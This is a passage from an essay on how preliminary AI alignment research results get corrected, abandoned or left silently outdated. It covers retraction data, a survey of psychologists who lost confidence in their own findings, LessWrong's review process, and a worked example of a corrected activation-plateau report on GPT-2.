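Other comments say only that the paper contains mistakes. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) looked for withdrawn papers with a clearly described error that a reader could detect in the text, and found 1,225 in the same dataset. It excluded papers with vague comments, but also those with errors outside the text, such as bugs in code. It also notes that a number of authors used exactly the same words to blame a crucial sign error in equation 1. The wording seems to have been a template in arXiv's early years.

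*Beyond Correctness* (2026) examines 26 mathematics papers that their authors withdrew because someone else had already proved the result. The withdrawal notices for 14 of them do not identify the earlier work.

Journal retractions have different causes. Among about 12,650 retracted papers whose titles and years matched entries in a collection of AI training texts, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% and plagiarism for 11%, according to *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026). Another 22% involved manipulated peer review or paper mills (businesses that sell fake research). In Pesquisa FAPESP's *Retracted studies*, Vedran Katavić, who studies retractions, explains the difference by saying that peer review generally catches factual and methodological errors before publication, while people post preprints to be first and not necessarily to be completely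 right. By this reasoning, interim reports should contain more honest errors than journal articles do, though nobody has measured this.

A formal retraction doesn't reliably reach readers either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* describes a random sample of 397 retracted papers, 53% of which had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those works may have cited the paper to criticise it. But of 24 citations that the researchers checked, none mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. The researchers present these 24 as individual cases, not as a rate.

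### Preprints whose conclusions changed

Withdrawal is an extreme step, and authors can change their conclusions without it. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the first versions of 184 biomedical preprints, about half of them on COVID-19, with the journal articles that followed. Four people judged whether each change in the abstract altered the meaning.

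A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts (about 15 papers) and 7.2% of the others (about 7). More than half of all abstracts had only minor changes, such as a slightly stronger or weaker claim. The article contradicted its preprint in only one of the 184 pairs.

Slower papers may change more often than the ones in this sample, which journals had published very quickly. Only 3 to 4% of the preprints from that period had appeared in a journal by the end of April 2020, and the rest had no published version to compare. Outside COVID-19 research, papers with unchanged abstracts tended to appear sooner than those with minor changes.

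The study can't show what caused the changes, so a changed conclusion doesn't necessarily mean that the preprint was wrong. Referees may have asked for the change, or the authors may have collected more data. Some preprints had also already been through a round of review when they appeared.

*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* covers a narrower group of 139 studies of treatments and other measures, each of which had more than one version. The conclusion in the abstract changed in 24% of them. In 21%, the size of an effect changed by at least 10% or a result crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Early figures on whether a treatment works appear to be less stable than biomedical conclusions in general, at least during a pandemic.

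Brierley and colleagues also tried to measure the changes by computer. Some abstracts with a completely new conclusion had almost the same wording as before, while other abstracts had been rearranged throughout without changing in meaning. Comparing LessWrong's stored revisions by computer would have the same problem, because an edit as small as adding "not" can reverse a claim, so anyone looking for silent corrections would have to read the revisions.

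### Psychologists who stopped believing their own results

All these counts cover only what authors did in public. The Loss-of-Confidence Project also looked for doubts that researchers had kept to themselves. It grew out of an online discussion among psychologists after Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped report.

*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-part project. The first part was an open call for statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in the central result of one of their own papers. They had to have lost confidence because of a problem with the study's design or analysis, and they had to accept responsibility for that problem. Psychologists whose only reason was that others had failed to repeat the result did not qualify.

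The project received statements about six studies in the first round and seven in the second. Julia Strand had reported that a moving circle on a screen made it easier to understand speech in noise. She later found that her program had delayed the timer whenever the circle was absent, and this error had produced the whole effect. Simine Vazire, whose paper had 740 citations, had run many more analyses than she reported and had chosen the results that made the best story.

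Seven of the 13 statements described choices of this second kind, in which researchers try several analyses and report the most favourable. Readers can rarely detect this from the finished paper, so it may never become known unless the authors disclose it.

In the second part, 316 scientists, many of them psychologists, completed an anonymous survey. Of the 316, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether their case counted. Those who had lost confidence described the case for which they felt most responsible, and only 17% of these cases were public. The scientists had mostly disclosed the public cases in a later paper, a conference talk or a social media post, none of which was directly linked to the original article.

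So for every public case there were about five that the scientist had kept private. Roughly 7% of all respondents had both lost confidence in a finding and made it public in the case they described. The most common reasons for silence were these:

| Reason for not going public | Share of those with a private case |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
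| Worry about hurting coauthors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Not knowing how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

Rohrer and colleagues warn that the respondents are not representative. Respondents found the survey through social media and mailing lists, some of them devoted to research methods, and people with doubts about their own work may have been more likely to answer. The 44% is also a share of scientists rather than findings, so a researcher with 50 papers who doubts one of them counts the same as someone who doubts all five of theirs.

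The ratio of private to public cases is probably more useful than the 44% for judging alignment research. Unless that ratio is far off, public corrections are a poor guide to what researchers believe about their old results.

### What a low correction rate can mean

Leaving aside corrections of claims that were right all along, the rate is a product of two shares:

correction rate = share of reports that are wrong × share of wrong reports that the authors correct

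Readers can learn little from the product alone, as an invented example shows. Two groups of researchers each publish 100 interim reports and correct four of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong reports that the authors correct | 4 | 4 |
| Correction rate | 4% | 4% |
| Share of wrong reports corrected | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong reports among the 96 without a correction | 1 (about 1%) | 36 (about 38%) |

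A group that makes few errors and admits nearly all of them can have the same correction rate as one that makes many and admits few. Readers can trust an uncorrected report from the first group but have reason to be wary of one from the second, and the correction rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Now suppose that group B becomes more open and corrects half of its wrong reports. Its research is no worse than before, but its correction rate rises from 4% to 20%, which readers could mistake for a drop in quality. They are better off, because only 20 of the 80 uncorrected reports are wrong.

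*A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found that the share of retracted articles in a large database of journal articles rose almost twentyfold in 25 years. Editors and readers probably found more of the bad articles and acted on them more often, since articles are unlikely to have become twenty times less reliable. The researchers identified retractions by a label in the article's title, so more consistent labelling could also explain part of the rise.

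Measuring how often reports are wrong, separately from how often authors admit it, requires an independent check. The most direct way is to draw a random sample of interim reports and have other people repeat the experiments without knowing which reports have been corrected. In a sample of 50 reports from each group, they should find two or three wrong reports in group A and about 20 in group B, a difference too large to be due to chance. Dividing the correction rate by the error rate gives the share of errors that authors correct. For group B, this is 4% divided by 40%, or 10%.

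The sample has to be random because researchers normally repeat results that they want to build on. The first sparse autoencoder report had a replication within seven months, but it was far from a typical post. Replication also has limits. A failed replication may be the replicator's own mistake, and some teams, such as the one that studied goal-directedness in 2024, do not release their code. Replicators can also confirm every number in a post and leave its misleading tone uncorrected, and tone was the main problem with Redwood's first post on its injury classifier.

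An anonymous survey would take much less work. MATS already surveys its alumni and could ask whether they still believe the main claim of each post they wrote and, if not, whether they have said so publicly. This would show how many problems authors know about but haven't disclosed, though not how many errors they have never noticed.

Paying readers to find mistakes is another option. The blog Nintil has a public log that lists each error, who found it and the reward, which has ranged from $4 to $64 and was once a drink. If a programme offered such rewards for a random set of old posts and received many valid reports, the earlier lack of reports would have meant that few people had checked.

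### Easy to correct, but nobody has to

There is good reason to expect more corrections in informal posts than in journal articles. An author can add a note to a forum post within minutes, without an editor's permission, as Stefan did when later work cast doubt on his baseline. The note can also be tentative, so a researcher who is not sure enough to retract a claim can still write that they have become less confident in it. This should help with the most common reason for silence in the survey.

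Some bloggers correct themselves routinely. Astral Codex Ten has a numbered list of mistakes that had reached its 46th entry by May 2022. One entry apologises for misdescribing a writer's position. About a year later, after reading the writer's book, the blogger added that the original description had been right and the apology mistaken. A journal would be very unlikely to revise its record twice over such a small matter.

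Nobody requires forum authors to correct or withdraw preliminary claims. An information scientist quoted by Pesquisa FAPESP notes that journal editors often retract articles without the authors' consent, whereas authors usually withdraw preprints themselves. On LessWrong, moderators' listed duties include reviewing new posts, removing spam and keeping discussions productive, but not checking whether old claims still hold, so an interim report stays as it is if its author loses interest.

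The survey suggests that the effort of publishing a correction is not the main obstacle. Only a quarter of the scientists who had kept a case private said they lacked a suitable place to publish it, which is the problem a forum solves best. Nearly half thought the finding had attracted too little attention to be worth correcting. That excuse is even more tempting to someone whose post drew a dozen comments, and who can also feel that the word "preliminary" was enough warning. Coauthors' feelings matter in both settings, perhaps more in a small field where a trainee's coauthor may be a mentor or a future employer.

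Corrections are uncommon in journals too, despite formal obligations. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) draws on 49,268 entries since 1997, including retractions, corrections and expressions of concern. Rohrer and colleagues put the number of academic articles at more than a million a year. Even allowing for publishers outside the comparison, only a small fraction of published articles receive a formal notice.

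Informal publication probably helps authors who already want to correct something, but does little to persuade the rest. A mild obligation might achieve more. For example, a training programme could ask its fellows, a year after each post, to say in one line whether they still stand by its main claim. If an author replied "yes, as far as I know", readers would learn that the author still believed the claim, which they can't infer from the lack of a correction.

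## How to find out where an old preliminary result stands

Nobody has to mark an old forum post as wrong, finished or abandoned, so a reader who wants to rely on one has to check its status. Checks can take anywhere from minutes to days, and some depend on a stranger's reply. It helps to write down the exact claim first, because a report often makes several, and later work may support one and weaken another.

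### Eight steps in order of cost

1. Read the top of the post and its newest comments. Redwood put its main notice at the top, and one of the causal scrubbing authors put later doubts in a comment. Searching the page for "edit" and "update" takes seconds and also finds notes further down. The lack of a note proves little, since many authors never add one.
2. Look at the later posts that link to it. The forum software lists these under the post with their dates and points, so a reader can find critics and successors that the author never mentioned. The list leaves out papers on other sites and any successor that does not link back.
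3. Read the authors' later work. It shows whether they continued, changed the question or moved on. Forum accounts often show only a first name or a pseudonym, and a co-author may have published the sequel, so it is worth looking up everyone involved.
4. Search arXiv by author and question. Titles are unreliable even for a single project. The LASR Labs team's paper on stable regions has one title on arXiv and another at a NeurIPS workshop, where Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) called it *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute*. A promising paper still has to pass the test for successors. If nothing turns up, the authors may simply have found a paper too much work.
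5. Compare versions of the paper. Differences between the first and the newest abstract can reveal claims that the authors weakened or dropped, such as Redwood's tenfold speed-up. A change is not proof of an error, though.
6. Read the citing papers that test the claim. Many citations only mention a result as background or borrow a method. To tell the difference, find the citation in the text and read the sentences around it. A long list of citations can make a result look well supported when nobody has tested it.
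7. Check the code. Running it shows whether the numbers are reproducible, and reading it can uncover bugs. However, correct code also faithfully reproduces a badly designed experiment.
8. Ask the authors. A narrow question works best, such as whether they still believe the claim and would cite it today. As the survey by Rohrer and colleagues suggests, authors may well have doubts that they never published. A missing reply means nothing.

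Someone who wants to mention a result in passing can reasonably stop after the fourth step, but anyone planning to spend months building on it should go through all eight.

### The plateau report as a reader finds it today

Stefan's July 2024 report on GPT-2 is a good test because its correction is public and well documented. The report claimed that pushing an activation towards another real activation changes the output sooner than pushing it in a random direction. Stefan lost confidence in this claim in September 2024, when Lee and Heimersheim showed that he had subtracted the original activation when computing his directions.

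| Step | What the reader finds | Does it reveal the corrected baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary and conclusion | The original claim, with no warning | No |
| 1. Page search for "edit" | Stefan's note, in the middle of the core results | Yes |
| 1. Comments | A discussion of trivial explanations | No |
| 2. Links from later posts | Seven posts and nine comments | Yes, in one of the posts |
| 3. The author's later posts | Newer work on plateaus | Probably not, because Daniel Lee posted the correction |
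| 4. arXiv search for "Heimersheim" and "sensitive directions" | The preprint by Lee and Heimersheim | Yes |
| 5. Comparison with an early copy | The note is missing from the early copy | Yes |
| 6. Other papers that cite the report | Mentions of plateaus, and uses of the method | Usually not |
| 7. Code | Old notebooks that roughly reproduce the results | No |
| 8. Asking the author | An invitation to get in touch | Unnecessary, since the note gives his view |

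The first step is enough to find the correction, unless the reader skims. In the August 2026 copy of the post, Stefan still writes in the summary and the conclusion that both of his predictions hold. Many people read only these two parts of a long post, and they would miss the note.

The list of links has a similar problem because the site sorts it by points. In April 2026, the correction was last of the seven posts, with 28 points, while a list of project ideas was first, with 125. The correction's title includes the words "An Improved Baseline", which should help readers notice it if they reach the end of the list.

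A reader who looked only for the promised follow-up would probably miss the correction. Giglemiani and colleagues posted their paper 19 days after Lee's correction but still used the directions it calls into question.

The arXiv search works well because Lee and Heimersheim kept the phrase "sensitive directions" in their title. A search for "activation plateaus" alone could miss the preprint. Their abstract mentions only an improved baseline, so readers won't learn that the old baseline was the problem until they reach the list of contributions in the introduction.

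A paper can cite an old result without having tested it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, from 2026, cites the July report for the existence of plateaus and for the method of rotating an activation without changing its length. It does not cite the correction, although Heimersheim is an author of both. The researchers avoided the old problem by using differences between unrelated activations as their strictest control, but they did not point the problem out.

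Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) cite the report in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* for something closer to its other claim, about plateaus. They moved along a circle through two activations and measured how strongly a block of the model's layers stretched the space at each point. Between two real activations they found a zone of strong stretching, or barrier, which they compare to Stefan's observation. Pairs of artificial activations generally had no such barrier. Barrier height alone separated real from artificial pairs with a score of 0.938 to 0.996 in the three models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

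The 2026 paper supports the plateau result in newer and much larger models than GPT-2, but it doesn't test whether real directions are more sensitive than random ones. A reader who saw only that it cites the July report with approval could easily think it supported both claims.

Rerunning the notebooks would not help either, because they should produce the same curves from the same directions. Reading the post closely is more useful. Stefan explains in the appendix how he computed the directions, and he adds in a footnote that pushing towards another activation also dampens features that are already active. He called this dampening "slight" and left it out of his explanation. Lee and Heimersheim later showed that this was the weak point, but a reader who questioned the word "slight" could have spotted it in July.

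Copies made before a correction can also keep the uncorrected claim in circulation. Heimersheim's text of 5 July 2024 is available as a podcast episode read by a computer voice, and listeners can't tell from the episode that the written post has since changed.

### LessWrong's yearly review

Each December, LessWrong users begin to reassess the posts of the previous calendar year. In *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the organisers asked users which posts had withstood "further and extended scrutiny". The review has three phases, which the organisers set out in *Are we full of bullshit?*, their announcement for the posts of 2024:

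1. In preliminary voting, users vote on how important a post was. A post needs at least two positive votes to continue.
2. In the discussion phase, which lasts a month, users write reviews. These are special comments that evaluate a post.
3. In the final vote, users choose among the posts with at least one review.

Stronger votes cost disproportionately more. A vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, strength 4 costs 10 and strength 9 costs 45, which fits the formula

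cost = n(n + 1) / 2

Each user has 500 points, enough for 11 votes of strength 9 or 50 of strength 4. The site scales down the votes of anyone who uses more.

According to a dated index of forum posts, the review of 2024's posts opened on 1 December 2025, when they were between 11 and 23 months old. Stefan's report was almost 17 months old, and its correction had been public for nearly 15 months. The review therefore comes too late to warn the first people who read a wrong result. It may also miss later corrections, since work that overturns a result can take longer than two years.

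Few posts get far. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives these figures:

| Stage | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 14% |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 196 | 4% |
| Selected for display as the best of the year | 50 | 1% |

Nominated posts rose from 291 in the 2021 review to 339 in the next one and 671 in the 2024 review, but only 94 people wrote reviews for 2024. The organisers also used *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* to direct reviewers to the leading posts. An interim report with a few dozen points and a narrow technical subject needs two voters who remember it and one person willing to write about it, so the review will probably miss most such reports. The comments on Stefan's report don't include a review.

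The review also selects for quality more than it searches for errors. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* gives two obvious purposes, to list the best posts and to encourage writing of lasting value, along with some hoped-for side effects. A commenter on the 2024 announcement objected that the process does not try to falsify anything, and proposed an "anti-review" of posts that were popular but turned out to be false or confused. Another user replied that readers can already find such posts by looking for many points and poor review results. This method only works for popular posts, and a poor result may just mean that voters found a correct post unimportant.

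The rules can discourage criticism. A post with no reviews normally drops out before the final vote, but a critical review counts as a review and so helps the post advance. Someone who thinks a post is bad may therefore prefer to say nothing. One user suggested letting critics mark their reviews as critical, so that those reviews would not qualify a post for the vote.

When the site features a post, it also shows the opening of any critical review that has at least 10 points. It has done this for a widely praised post on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they work against their developers.

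LessWrong's general review was apparently not enough for alignment research. In January 2023, a post in the site's collection on the subject asked users to review alignment posts to work out what "a proper AI Alignment review" would look like.

### The shallow reviews of 2023 and 2025

The yearly review evaluates single posts, whereas the shallow reviews list whole lines of research. In the first shallow review, from 2023, Gavin and a small team complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why", or of what had only been renamed. They compiled an index of active research agendas. For most agendas, it gave a summary, why the work might help, some of the people involved, an estimate of full-time staff, recent outputs, critiques, funders and budget.

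The index is a poor record of abandonment because the team included an agenda only if they had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. An agenda that everyone had left would be missing. The team also left out governance, secret work, and most work by academics and ordinary labs who do not call it alignment. They warned that the text probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

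Even so, the index can help with individual posts. A title search had found no successor to the January 2023 request for comments on *Discovering Latent Knowledge*. But the index's entry on related methods lists a "Cadenza RFC" next to "the shape of concepts" among the year's outputs, and includes Cadenza among those working on the subject. The two outputs are probably the request for comments and the later post on concepts and their shape. The entry does not show that one continued the other, but it suggests that a group made the request and was still active that year, so it would have been premature to call the work abandoned.

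The 2025 edition, the third in the series, was broader. Arb Research, which produced it, processed every arXiv paper on alignment, all Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter. It organised about 800 links and released the data as a spreadsheet. The edition also tracked things that "didn't pan out", which the 2023 selection rule had largely excluded.

The work was still shallow, with about two hours spent on each entry. Arb Research ignored policy and security, and concentrated on papers and blog posts rather than shared documents, code repositories and chat servers. It tried to include early-stage work but admitted that it generally failed and mostly captured problems that someone could already write a paper about. Many interim reports fall outside that group. For Stefan's report, the most useful detail in the 2025 edition is his name in the entry on reverse engineering, which shows that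 he was still active in the field and worth asking about the report.

Comparing the editions might be the easiest way to spot abandoned agendas. If an agenda appears in the 2023 edition but not the 2025 one, its researchers may have abandoned or renamed it, or the reviewers may have changed their categories. Someone would need to check each gap by hand.

### Ways to mark a report's status

Several simple practices would spare readers most of these steps. There seem to be no controlled trials of these practices, so the evidence comes from existing forum features and single cases.

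A dated status line at the top of a post would help most. For Stefan's report it could read: "October 2026: Later work supports the plateaus. The sensitive directions result is doubtful (see Lee and Heimersheim). The project is finished." The line has to treat each claim separately, since a single label such as "outdated" would be wrong for the plateau result. The date matters because "we are still working on this" can stay on a page for years after it stops being true.

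Authors could also promise to review the post on a set date. Stefan's three months worked much like this, and the team kept to them. If an author misses the date, readers can at least tell that something changed, but authors will easily forget the promise unless a person or a program reminds them.

The EA Forum has come closest to trying this on a large scale, with a review of its first decade that was modelled on LessWrong's and encouraged authors to update their old posts. According to *Decade Review Update*, users nominated 592 posts. No count of the resulting updates seems to be available, and the forum now describes the scheme in the past tense.

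Closing notes take little effort to write, but people who tend to abandon projects silently are the least likely to write them. A training programme could address this by asking fellows for a note before they leave, while they still remember why they stopped.

When a new post links to an old one, the forum automatically adds a link back from the old post, and this worked in Stefan's case. The list of these links would be more useful if it showed posts by the same authors first and let readers sort by date. It would still leave out papers on arXiv, so authors would have to add those links themselves. Gurnee's post on reconstruction errors needs such a link, because work by others revised its main claim.

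An archived version preserves what the authors first claimed, and arXiv already provides one for papers. For forum posts, the podcast shows the danger of copies separated from the original, so an archived copy should begin with a link to the current version.

Automated search could find successors to old posts without their authors' help. Arb Research has shown that a small team can process a year's forum posts and alignment papers together, and Lin and colleagues have matched preprints to later papers with different titles. But nearly all pairs of a post and a paper are unrelated. Suppose a program examines 1,000 plausible pairs, of which 20 are true matches. If it recognises 90% of the true matches and wrongly accepts 5% of the other pairs, it reports 18 true matches and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its suggestions are right.

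That would be too unreliable for adding links automatically, but good enough to help a person, who would have to check 67 pairs instead of 1,000. The program could also send each suggestion to the post's author, who can usually confirm or reject it at a glance. It would still handle corrections poorly, because a program that compares topics and authors would rank Lee's correction and the two LASR Labs papers about equally. A reader would have to open all three to learn which one changes the standing of the July result.
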